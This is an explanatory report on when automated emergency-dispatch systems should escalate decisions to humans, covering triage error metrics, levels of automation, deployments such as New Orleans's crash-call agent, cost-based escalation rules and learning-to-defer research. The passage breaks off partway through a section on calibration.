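# When Automated Emergency Dispatch Should Hand the Decision to a Human

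## From emergency call to dispatched crew, and what is automated today

In emergency dispatch, a dispatch centre (in the United States, a 911 centre) takes a call for help, establishes where the caller is and what has happened, decides how fast help has to get there, chooses which ambulance, fire engine or patrol car to send, and tells the caller what to do in the meantime. The call-taker questions the caller and the dispatcher assigns crews, though in a small centre one person does both. Triage means sorting calls or patients by how urgently they need help.

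Call-takers and dispatchers have used software for decades, mostly maps, databases and scripts. Some centres now also use statistical models that estimate from the call how ill a patient is, and conversational agents that talk with the caller in ordinary speech. Both make mistakes, so both need a rule for escalation, which means passing a decision to a person before the machine acts on it. How good a rule is depends on which decision it covers, and even a short emergency call involves about seven decisions.

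### One call, seven decisions

Suppose a man dials the emergency number at breakfast time because his mother, who is 71, is on the kitchen floor and "breathing funny".

The telephone network routes his call to the centre that covers his area, and a person answers. Police chief Ramos says in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that the core of the job has barely changed since the 1980s: a human picks up, types the details into a system, sets the priority and sends someone. There are narrow exceptions, such as in New Orleans, where software screens some duplicate calls about car crashes when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

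The next step is to establish the location. A mobile phone usually sends an estimate of its position with the call, and the centre's computer-aided dispatch software (the database and live map the whole room uses) matches that estimate to an address. The call-taker still asks for the address, to confirm the software's match and to get any floor or flat number, which the map doesn't show.

The call-taker then questions the caller. Most medical call-takers work from a scripted protocol, a fixed tree of questions in which each answer determines the next. The Medical Priority Dispatch System, a commercial protocol used by centres in many countries, asks early on whether the patient is awake and breathing, then branches by main complaint. As the son's answer shows, much still depends on the call-taker's judgment. In the first minutes after a heart stops, some patients gasp, which a relative can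 mistake for breathing. If the call-taker enters "breathing: yes", the script follows the wrong branch.

Several of the newer tools work at this step. A cardiac arrest detector processes live call audio and alerts the call-taker if the conversation resembles those from earlier arrests. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, dispatchers are piloting an assistant named Cora that logs notes and addresses during real 911 calls and displays reference material. It does not replace the protocol or dictate what to ask, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* records a September 2026 partnership between APCO, a professional body, and the company GovWorx to build APCO's own scripted protocols into an assistance tool.

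After the questions, the protocol converts the answers into a priority code. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System, the codes run from Omega and Alpha for minor complaints up to Echo for a patient who may be dying, and each ambulance service decides in advance what to send for each code. On an ordinary medical call, an existing rule therefore sets the priority. The call-taker uses judgement to understand the answers correctly and, where local policy permits, to override the result. A statistical model can then rank patients more finely, for instance when low-priority patients are waiting because no ambulance is free.

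The dispatcher chooses the crew. The dispatch software tracks where each vehicle is and whether it is free, looks up what the code requires, and recommends a unit. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation or change it, for example if she has just heard on the radio that a bridge is shut. When she confirms her choice, the software alerts the crew and sends the address to the vehicle.

Meanwhile the human call-taker is reading instructions to the son, again from the script: lay her flat, put the heel of your hand on the centre of her chest. The seventh decision, re-assessment, continues until the crew arrives. The call-taker stays on the line or rings back, and if the mother gets worse he changes the code, after which the dispatcher may divert a closer ambulance. The first code is therefore provisional, and the centre can correct a bad one as long as somebody is still listening to the caller.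 That is easier to arrange when the caller is on the line with a person than when software has already sent the caller to a website.

### Measuring the errors

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, which delays help to someone who needs it now. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, which sends an ambulance with its siren on to someone who could have waited and makes it unavailable to whoever calls next.

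Take 1,000 invented calls, of which 100 are true emergencies, and a program that flags the ones it rates as urgent.

| | True emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 90 | 90 (over-triage) | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 (under-triage) | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other calls that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 180, or 50%. Half of the alerts a call-taker sees are therefore false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

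Positive predictive value also depends on how rare the emergency is. If only 10 of the 1,000 calls are emergencies, the same program catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so the share of alerts that are correct drops to about 8%.

Real detectors behave this way. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of medical dispatch research since 2021, summarises a 2023 study by Blomberg and colleagues of a cardiac-arrest detector already in service. The detector had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 97.1%, yet only 17.1% of its alerts were for actual cardiac arrests. These figures imply that about seven in every thousand calls were cardiac arrests. The arrests it missed often involved a language barrier, a misleading description of symptoms, or a caller who reported normal breathing, as in the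 invented call above.

Under-triage and over-triage rates need careful reading because authors divide by different totals. In the table, the 10 missed emergencies are 10% of all emergencies but only 1% of all calls. In another study in the review, Wang and colleagues compared a model with call-centre specialists. The model was right more often (60.8% against 47.6%) and over-triaged less (31.1% against 45.7%), but it under-triaged more (8.1% against 6.7%). Each set of three figures adds up to 100%, so these are shares of all calls. A service that puts avoiding missed emergencies above everything else could reasonably reject the model despite its higher accuracy.

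### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Automation is a matter of degree, and the usual scale for measuring it comes from work on undersea robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation for a single decision. The table summarizes them, with invented examples for the choice of an ambulance.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
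|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The dispatcher works from a wall map |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A list of every free ambulance |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The three nearest |
| 4 | Suggests one | One recommended ambulance |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | The dispatcher presses "accept" and the crew gets the alert |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The crew gets the alert after 15 seconds unless the dispatcher cancels |
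| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The assignment appears on the dispatcher's screen |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The assignment sits in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Only unusual assignments appear on the screen |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no role for a person | The dispatcher can neither see nor change the assignment |

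Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, which means that nothing happens until a person approves it. At levels 6 and 7 the human is on the loop, which means that the machine acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The fixed delay at level 6 is a veto window. At level 8 a dispatcher supervises in name only, because she can hardly recall an ambulance that she does not know has left. Levels 9 and 10 are full automation.

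A single number for a whole dispatch centre would be misleading, though, because a system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In dispatch, the first and last are already heavily automated. The caller's position arrives without anyone asking for it, and after the dispatcher's keystroke the alert reaches the crew without further human work. Automation of analysis is mixed, and most centres stay at level 4 or 5 for selecting the decision.

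When a conversational agent answers a call, concludes that the caller needs a different office, and gives out the number, it performs all four of the model's functions without human approval. The stakes are low if the caller wanted, for example, the parking department.

### What is running in 2026

Such agents are the most visible form of automation in American dispatch, and nearly all the reported ones answer non-emergency lines, which handle matters such as noise complaints and lost property. They appeal to dispatch centers because call volume is high. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* cites a National Emergency Number Association figure of over 240 million 911 calls a year nationwide and a federal estimate that non-emergency calls exceed 60% of the load in some places. The same staff often answer both kinds of call.

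The best-described case is San Diego County, where the sheriff's office put an agent named Hyper on its non-emergency line in March 2026. The line receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. Police1 reported that staff spent six months testing the system, gave it tens of thousands of recordings so that it could learn local place names and jargon, and tried to confuse it. They then let it answer live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, with people in the room ready to step in. It began round-the-clock service only after it had handled the 12 busiest hours of the day.

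Hyper now answers up to 20% of the non-emergency calls, or at most 360 a day. It asks what the call is about, then answers the question, texts a link, or transfers the caller. It sends calls that sound like emergencies to the emergency queue, and calls it cannot handle to a 911 operator. Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre, told Police1 that waits on the non-emergency line had halved, though his office was still collecting data. He also said that Hyper takes no 911 calls and that "we are not trying to make Hyper a dispatcher". Some of his dispatchers had misunderstood this and worried that they would need the system's permission to send a deputy.

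Other places report bigger shares. In Norfolk, Virginia, an agent handles over 40% of non-emergency calls, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. The city's 911 manager hopes this will speed up emergency response but gave no figures showing that it has. Snohomish County's agent has taken more than 220,000 calls since 2024. In Utah, 24 of the 28 emergency call centres were already using the technology when the Salt Lake centre was preparing to adopt it, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. None of these figures measures how many callers got the right answer.

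In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI agent took close to 5,000 calls in about two months and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. Early on, it wrongly told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county's practice is to send an officer to every crash. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* takes this account of the crash calls from a local station, which got it from one of the dispatchers. Nobody appears to have counted the affected callers. The case matters because declining to send anyone is also a dispatch decision, and the agent made it alone, at the fully automated end of the Sheridan and Verplank scale, on a line that officials regard as the safe place to automate.

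Software advises dispatchers on the emergency calls themselves. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A partly machine-written digest, NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, adds that the tool suggests which callers could go to a nurse line instead of getting an ambulance quickly, and that city officials say dispatchers make the final decision. The nurse-line detail needs a better source. If it is right, mistakes in the tool's advice could lead to under-triage, the more dangerous of the two errors.

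Outside the United States, the best-documented uses are in Scandinavia. Danish call-takers have used the cardiac-arrest detector on live emergency calls. Swedish researchers evaluated a similar detector, which recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for the dispatchers. In one of the field's two randomized trials, Swedish dispatchers used a risk score to decide which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance. With both the detectors and the risk score, a person makes the decision.

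Surveys from 2026 give figures between 23% and about 70% for how common this automation is, mostly because they asked different people about different things. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a "State of AI in Public Safety" survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only considering a tool, so the share using one must be lower, possibly much lower. It is also given as a share of centres, although the respondents were individuals. The respondents thought that AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff.

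Intrado (2026), a company that supplies 911 networks, says that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026) describes a software firm's survey of 1,975 people across policing, prisons, fire, ambulance and dispatch. In that survey, 23% said they use AI in their daily work, and half of the agencies had no policy on it. Police1's *Artificial intelligence, drones and robotics are redefining what's possible* reported the highest figure, roughly 70%, from a survey of over 1,000 first responders that a telecoms company sponsored. That figure counts AI used "in some capacity" anywhere in the agency. None of these figures distinguishes programs that type up calls from programs that rank patients, so they don't measure how much dispatching is automated.

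No AI system in the deployments described here sends a crew to an emergency without a person involved. Intrado, a supplier, makes the broader claim that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident without "explicit human authorization". That claim describes how things ought to work as much as how they do, and it covers only what the industry calls AI. It would not cover a fixed rule in ordinary dispatch software that alerts a fire station as soon as a call-taker enters a code. Still, no source here reports a counterexample to Intrado's claim.

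### The state of the research

There is little published evidence on AI in emergency dispatch, although it is already used on calls. Lee and colleagues searched six databases for peer-reviewed studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch from January 2021 to August 2026. From 692 records, they included 18 studies, eight of them from Europe. Eleven tried to recognise or classify the patient's condition, most often cardiac arrest. Five dealt with dispatch decisions such as priority and routing, and two built simulations or datasets.

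Eleven of the studies developed a model on past records and tested it on data from the same source. None of them tested its model on independent data, such as records from another city, and none assessed calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match actual frequencies (of the cases that a model gives a 10% risk, about 10% should turn out to be serious). Lee and colleagues rated all eleven at high risk of bias. A single reviewer made those ratings, and the team added them only after peer reviewers raised the matter, so they may be less reliable than they look. The missing tests are a firmer reason for caution, because a centre that wants to escalate every case above a certain risk needs accurate risk estimates, and nobody has shown that these models provide them.

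The eleven studies also differ on whether the models beat people. Chin and colleagues' model was slightly less accurate than dispatchers (75.0% against 76.8%). Other models beat existing practice by wide margins when tested on their own studies' data.

Of the other seven studies, two evaluated a cardiac-arrest detector after it had gone into service, three used simulated calls or written scenarios, and two were randomized trials, which found no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, were the main model in only two studies, and neither involved a real caller. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request should come first in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of the cases where the paramedics were unanimous. GPT-4o Mini is a small model from 2024, and later ones may well do better. The study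 also tested agreement on written cases that were tidier than most actual calls.

Lee and colleagues excluded conference papers and preprints, where much machine-learning work first appears, so 18 is an undercount of what researchers have tried. Their review also covers only medical dispatch, not the automated agents on police and county non-emergency lines. Almost all public information about those agents' performance comes from their vendors and the agencies that bought them.

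## How an escalation rule is written

The simplest escalation rules involve no estimate of risk. Software checks whether a call meets a condition and sends it to a person if it doesn't. The best-documented example on an emergency line is in New Orleans, where an automated agent has answered some 911 calls about car crashes since autumn 2023.

### The New Orleans rule

A crash on a busy road sets off a burst of nearly identical calls. In Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, Karl Fasold, who runs the city's 911 agency, put the number at 20 or more per crash. Calls queue in order of arrival, so someone reporting a heart attack can wait behind a dozen drivers reporting a wreck the centre already knows about.

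Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out the rule. The agent answers only if every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported and known to responders. It tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at a named location. Any answer but "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the answer is "yes", the agent says that the centre is aware of the accident, asks the caller to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says that they may hang up otherwise.

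This prevents the most obvious disaster, because a woman whose husband collapses next to a crash scene won't answer "yes" and so goes to a person. Fox News reports that callers the software can't understand also go to a person, and that the agent cannot dispatch a crew, set a call's urgency or end a call. When speech recognition fails, it therefore usually delays the caller by a few seconds.

The condition that all call-takers are busy matters as much as the question. Under it, the agent never takes a call that a free call-taker could have answered, so its performance should be compared with waiting on hold. Fasold told Audacy that callers reach a human 90% of the time.

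The remaining errors mostly involve callers who say "yes". A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about an eighth of a square kilometre, which in a city can contain several junctions and more than one crash. A driver who sees a second collision around the corner and doesn't know the street names may well agree that he is calling about "the accident". Human dispatchers make this mistake too. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a professor and former helicopter paramedic, recalls treating a critically injured patient when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident until someone wondered why anyone would call 20 minutes later, with helicopters already circling. It was another crash. Wood doubts that an AI system would have noticed. Under the published New Orleans rule it would have no chance to, since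 the agent doesn't ask when the crash happened or what the vehicles look like.

A caller who says "yes" and hangs up may have information the centre lacks. The agent asks people to stay on the line if they have further information, but a caller can't know what the centre has already heard. If the first caller reported a dented bumper and the fifteenth saw a passenger thrown from a car, the fifteenth may assume that 911 already knows. Fasold told Audacy that these calls don't count as abandoned, so his staff don't call back, though the number and recording stay on file. According to Fox News, a caller who hangs up while waiting in the human queue can still get a call-back.

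The rule also depends on the first report being right. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports that during the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed many people, the agent answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a human. The incident was classified as a hit-and-run, though only for about 20 seconds. The article doesn't explain how the first two calls could have met the condition that a crash was already on record.

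No one knows how often any of this happens. The agency reviewed every call the agent handled in its first three months and told Fox News that it found no false positives or false negatives. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* notes that the agent handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash, and that the agency did not define what it meant by calls being "processed properly". A reviewer who listens to a recording can confirm that the agent followed the rule, but she can't easily tell whether a caller who said "yes, thank you" was looking at a different car.

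### Reserving types of call for people

Most centres that use automated agents write broader rules, based on what the call is about. Police1 published a typical list by Mike Moulton, a retired police chief who now consults for Flock Safety, which sells technology to police. He reserves for people any crime in progress, violence, medical and fire emergencies, domestic disputes, suicidal callers, and calls involving children or vulnerable adults. He leaves noise, parking, fireworks, status updates and repeat calls about the same incident to software. Norfolk sorts calls by what the caller needs and sends those that require police or firefighters to a live operator, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Callers there can also say "I want to speak to an agent", which is a sensible backstop because they sometimes know better than the software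 how serious the situation is.

All such lists depend on someone or something first classifying the call correctly. Reserving domestic violence calls for people doesn't help if the software classifies a woman's call as a pizza order. Pretending to order a pizza is a known way to ask for help when an abuser is in the room. Wood gives this example and also notes that in some places "this patient's got the sugar" means a diabetic emergency.

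Craighead County's agent in Arkansas uses a cruder test. Taylor reports that it sends callers straight to a dispatcher if they say "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". Trigger words are easy to check and quick to act on, but these three would miss "my mother won't wake up" and flag a complaint about a car parked at a fire hydrant.

How a rule handles calls its author didn't foresee matters more than how long its list is. The New Orleans rule lists the calls the machine may handle and sends everything else to a person, so an omission takes up staff time. A trigger-word rule lists what the machine must hand over and lets it keep the rest, so an omission can leave a caller without the help he needed. The Craighead agent made this second kind of error early on, when it advised crash callers to file a report online. The New Orleans arrangement is clearly safer for an emergency line, though trigger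 words are acceptable on a line for lost property.

Fasold makes the same distinction in Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). He says a mistake by an AI system is "an inconvenience" on the city's non-emergency line, but on 911 "someone could die". In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, he says his agency will not extend the tool to other kinds of 911 call until it can ensure that the tool works. His argument depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and putting numbers on that harm produces an escalation rule for cases that no list anticipates.

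### Putting a price on each mistake

Let p be the probability that the case is life-threatening, given everything the caller has said so far. Let C_M be the cost of missing a true emergency, C_F the cost of a needless response, and c_H the cost of asking a person.

If the machine sends nobody, its expected loss is p·C_M. If it sends help, its expected loss is (1−p)·C_F. Acting alone, it should choose whichever is smaller, so its loss is

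min(p·C_M, (1−p)·C_F).

Escalating costs c_H, plus whatever the person can be expected to lose through her own mistakes. Call that L_H. The machine should escalate when

min(p·C_M, (1−p)·C_F) > c_H + L_H.

If C_M = 100, C_F = 1 and c_H = 0.3, a missed emergency is as bad as 100 needless ambulance runs, and asking a person is 0.3 times as bad as one needless run. These numbers are invented to show how the rule behaves. With no person to ask, the machine should send help whenever p is above C_F/(C_M + C_F), which is 1/101, or about 1%.

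If the human never errs, L_H = 0. When p is low, the machine would send nobody, so escalation is better if 100p is more than 0.3, which means p is above 0.003. When p is high, the machine would send help, so escalation is better if 1−p is more than 0.3, which means p is below 0.70. The human should therefore see every case between 0.3% and 70%. The machine can handle the rest, sending nobody below that range and an ambulance above it.

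Real people miss some emergencies, so suppose the person misses 10% of them and makes no other error. These misses add 0.1 × p × 100, or 10p, to the expected loss from handing over the call. The lower limit rises only slightly, from 0.0030 to 0.0033. The upper limit falls from 0.70 to about 0.064, because it is now the point where 1−p = 0.3 + 10p, or p = 0.7/11. The table gives the expected loss from each choice for four calls.

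| Probability of a life threat | Send nobody | Send help | Ask a perfect person | Ask a person who misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 20.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 9.30 |

In the third row, the machine should send the ambulance without asking a human, even though the chance that the caller is dying is only one in five. A perfect human would help by cancelling the four runs in five that are needless. But the fallible one also cancels one in ten of the runs that are needed, and with missed emergencies weighted 100 to 1 against needless runs, that harm outweighs the benefit. Even a person who misses only 1% of emergencies brings the upper limit down to 0.35.

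Delay has the same effect. Asking a person takes time, which matters only if the emergency is real. If the wait does 5% of the harm of a miss, it adds 5p to the expected loss from escalating, and the upper limit drops to about 0.12 even if the person makes no mistakes.

All this assumes that p is accurate and that the machine is allowed to send help by itself, and a dispatch centre cannot take either for granted today.

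There is also a limit to what a human opinion is worth. The machine's own loss is highest at p = 1/101, where sending and not sending are equally bad, and equals 100/101, or about 0.99. If c_H is higher than that, no case is worth escalating, even to a perfect human, because the machine can always send an ambulance and risk nothing worse than one needless run. If the person misses 10% of emergencies, the limit on c_H drops to 0.89.

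A centre can reach this ceiling on a busy night, because c_H rises with the backlog. Specialist dispatchers already adjust to their workload. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes a critical-care hub where the threshold for examining a call in detail is not fixed, and staff look into more calls when it is quiet.

The New Orleans rule fits this scheme quite well. It applies only when all call-takers are busy, which is when c_H is high. It also requires that the call come from inside the 200-metre circle and that the caller answer "yes", and for such calls p, the chance of a new emergency, is low. The agency fixed both cut-offs in advance instead of estimating either quantity, which makes the rule rigid but easy to audit.

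### Every triage model has a cost ratio

A system's decisions can imply a cost ratio, C_M to C_F, even if its designer never set one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated this ratio for language models using written medical cases. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to an emergency department. They then found the ratio that best explained the model's answers across many cases. A model that refers patients at a 5% probability acts as if a miss is much worse than a needless visit, while one that waits for 60% acts as if the needless visit is worse.

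Yamin and colleagues had in mind a failure reported by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, under-triaged more than half of emergencies. In the 576 cases that Yamin and colleagues re-analysed, 64 of them emergencies, the service caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. Yet GPT-5-mini, the model reported to be behind the service, could rank the cases by risk very well. Instructing it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

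This suggests that some under-triage comes from a bad threshold and not from poor medical knowledge, and a threshold is much easier to fix. The evidence is uncertain, though, because the version of ChatGPT Health in question is no longer available, its instructions were never public, and it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would predict, even at the same false-alarm rate. When told how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than the instruction called for, and the smallest models without step-by-step reasoning hardly adjusted at all. A dispatch centre that writes "a miss is 100 times worse" into a prompt would have to check that the system acts accordingly.

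Researchers also choose very different ratios. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under three tables of penalties. One sets the penalty for a missed emergency at 50 and gives needless referral a low penalty. Another, for places where hospitals are nearly full, sets the penalty for a needless referral at 8. The same answers can therefore look safe under the first table and wasteful under the second.

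### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to decide predates these systems. C. K. Chow, an engineer working on machines that read printed characters, set it out in 1957 in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*. A smudged letter could be an "O" or a "Q", and a wrong guess might be worse than setting the page aside for a clerk. Chow treated "reject" as another possible output with its own loss and asked which output had the lowest expected loss. His 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* shows how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more.

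In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of t. The machine rejects whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 1−t. With only two possible answers, one always has a probability of at least one half, so the machine never rejects if t is one half or more. This limit on t is the same ceiling as the 0.99 above, but for errors with equal penalties.

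Many people have this version in mind when they say that a machine should ask when it is unsure. In dispatch, it can escalate the wrong cases. With t at 0.3, the same as c_H in the worked example, the machine escalates cases with p between 0.3 and 0.7. The cost rule, with a person who misses 10% of emergencies, escalates cases with p between 0.003 and 0.064, so the two ranges don't overlap. A model that is 98% sure a caller is fine is confident by ordinary standards, but at a cost ratio of 100 to 1, a person should hear that call. Chow's general formulation avoids this mistake by allowing unequal costs, but it still assigns rejection a fixed cost, regardless of who handles the rejected case.

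Learning to defer, a line of machine-learning research from the late 2010s, drops that assumption. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a model together with a rule for passing cases to an outside decision-maker, taking that decision-maker's mistakes and biases into account. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes their aim as improving the joint accuracy and fairness of the human and the machine. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag then gave a training method that is guaranteed to find the best possible division of cases between human and machine, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

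If consulting a person takes no time or effort and all errors are equally serious, the machine should pass a case to a person whenever the person is more likely to be right about it. The machine's confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to escalate. Take Wood's caller who says that the patient has "got the sugar". A model trained elsewhere might be confident that this is a remark about food, while any local call-taker would know that it means diabetes. That call should go to a person. If the model is unsure about a call but a person would be no better informed, escalating it is a poor use of the person's time.

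To learn such a rule, a developer needs to know what people decided on many calls and what was wrong with each patient. Dispatch centres log the decisions. Details of the patient's condition are usually in ambulance and hospital records, and may not exist if no crew visited the caller.

Live operation doesn't fill the gap by itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns its escalation rule while in use and gets feedback only on the cases it passes to an expert. If it overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case early on, it stops passing those cases on and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. The paper's remedy is to have the system use the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it escalates often at first and less as results come in. New Orleans has a version of the same problem, because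 a caller who says "yes" and hangs up leaves no outcome to learn from.

### What recent triage systems defer on

Most recent triage work is still closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assigns urgency levels to emergency-department patients using structured data, such as vital signs, and short text, such as the triage note. The model computes a confidence score for each patient from the completeness of the data, the uncertainty in each source, whether the two sources agree, and the gap between the most likely urgency level and the second most likely. If the score is below a set threshold, the model defers the case "for further assessment".

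During training, rating a patient too low carries a larger penalty than rating one too high, and the penalty grows with the number of levels by which the model is wrong. The model can reduce its expected penalty by giving risky cases a low confidence score, so the score comes to reflect risk as well as uncertainty. A target for average confidence stops it from deferring every case. However, the design does not represent the clinician who receives the deferred case. If the vital signs are missing and the note is three words long, the model defers even if a nurse could not rate the patient any better from the same information.

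A system can also hand over a decision by withholding its prediction. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* uses a second model to spot triage predictions that are probably wrong or highly uncertain and hides them from the clinician, who then decides unaided. The paper reports that this can improve joint performance, based on data from two hospitals and simulated clinicians. Saketos and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the expert is always right, which removes L_H from the inequality.

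None of these systems worked on emergency calls, and none measured how well the people it would hand over to perform. The lack of that measurement is a serious gap, because the upper limit in the worked example fell far when the person went from perfect to missing one emergency in ten.

On a live call, the software can also keep asking questions. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) let language models choose, at several points in a triage conversation, between committing to an urgency level and waiting for more information. Most models committed a quarter or half of the way through. Three clinicians who did the same exercise on 50 of the conversations tended to wait longer. An escalation rule therefore has to specify when in the call the software applies it. If it runs after the first sentence, p reflects little more than the caller's opening complaint.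 For example, the son who says his mother is "breathing funny" hasn't yet mentioned gasping.

### Rules that only go up

A one-way rule lets the software raise a call's priority but never lower it. The call goes out at the higher of two priorities, one from the call-taker's protocol and one from the software. The rule is appealing because the software can't turn a correct high priority into a low one. As long as call-takers work as they did before, all the software's own mistakes are over-triage.

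The earlier table of 1,000 calls, 100 of them emergencies, shows the benefit of this. Suppose call-takers and software each catch 90% of emergencies and wrongly flag 10% of other calls, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Missed emergencies | Needless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Call-takers alone | 10 | 90 |
| Software may only raise | 1 | 171 |
| Software may only lower | 19 | 9 |

The one-way rule prevents nine misses but adds 81 needless runs. It is worth having if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless run, and clearly so if a miss is 100 times as bad.

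In practice the gain would be smaller. Call-takers and software hear the same caller, and a language barrier or a report of normal breathing can mislead both. If they miss exactly the same emergencies, the one-way rule prevents no misses. The harm from a needless run also varies more than the arithmetic implies. It is small when other ambulances are idle and large when none is left, so a rule that can only add runs does the most damage on the busiest nights. Under this rule only a person can limit over-triage, so the sensible form lets the software propose a lower priority but requires a person to approve it.

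The cardiac-arrest detectors in Scandinavia already work roughly this way, since they alert the call-taker to a suspected arrest but have no signal for dismissing the suspicion. CRS-Triage is less strict, since its penalties push the model towards higher ratings without forbidding low ones.

*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of hospital outpatient queues, recommends the opposite arrangement. A senior nurse would have to confirm every Critical or High rating before the patient joined the queue, while lower ratings would need no confirmation. In the simulation, the software rated 24.6% of 248 patients as less urgent than their label in the dataset. Most of these were routine cases moved from Medium to Low, which the paper calls defensible. The arrangement may be reasonable for outpatients, because a false Critical rating pushes other people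 back and a few minutes' checking does little harm. In emergency dispatch, it would delay the most urgent cases while leaving those the software may have underrated unchecked.

The New Orleans agent is nearly one-way. It can't set a priority, and almost everything it does returns the caller to a person. The exception is its message that callers may hang up, which in effect closes a call that no human has heard. Seattle's tool, if the press account is right, also moves some calls downwards by suggesting the nurse line.

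## Whether the machine knows when it is unsure

The cost rule works only if p, the probability of a life threat, is accurate, and some of the rule's limits on p are very small. In the worked example with a person who misses 10% of emergencies, the machine sends nobody below 0.33%, hands the call to the person between 0.33% and 6.4%, and sends an ambulance above that. A centre can use these limits only if, among calls the machine rates at 0.2% risk, about two in every thousand are emergencies.

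### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

To check calibration, a centre sorts past calls with known outcomes by the model's predicted risk, splits them into bins, and compares the average predicted risk in each bin with the share of its calls that were emergencies. The table shows this comparison for an invented model and 10,000 calls, with 1,000 in each bin.

| Bin | Average stated risk | Emergencies expected | Emergencies found | True risk |
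|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 4 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 15 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 3% | 30 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 7 | 6% | 60 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 8 | 12% | 120 | 125 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 240 | 220 | 22.0% |
| 10 | 52% | 520 | 450 | 45.0% |

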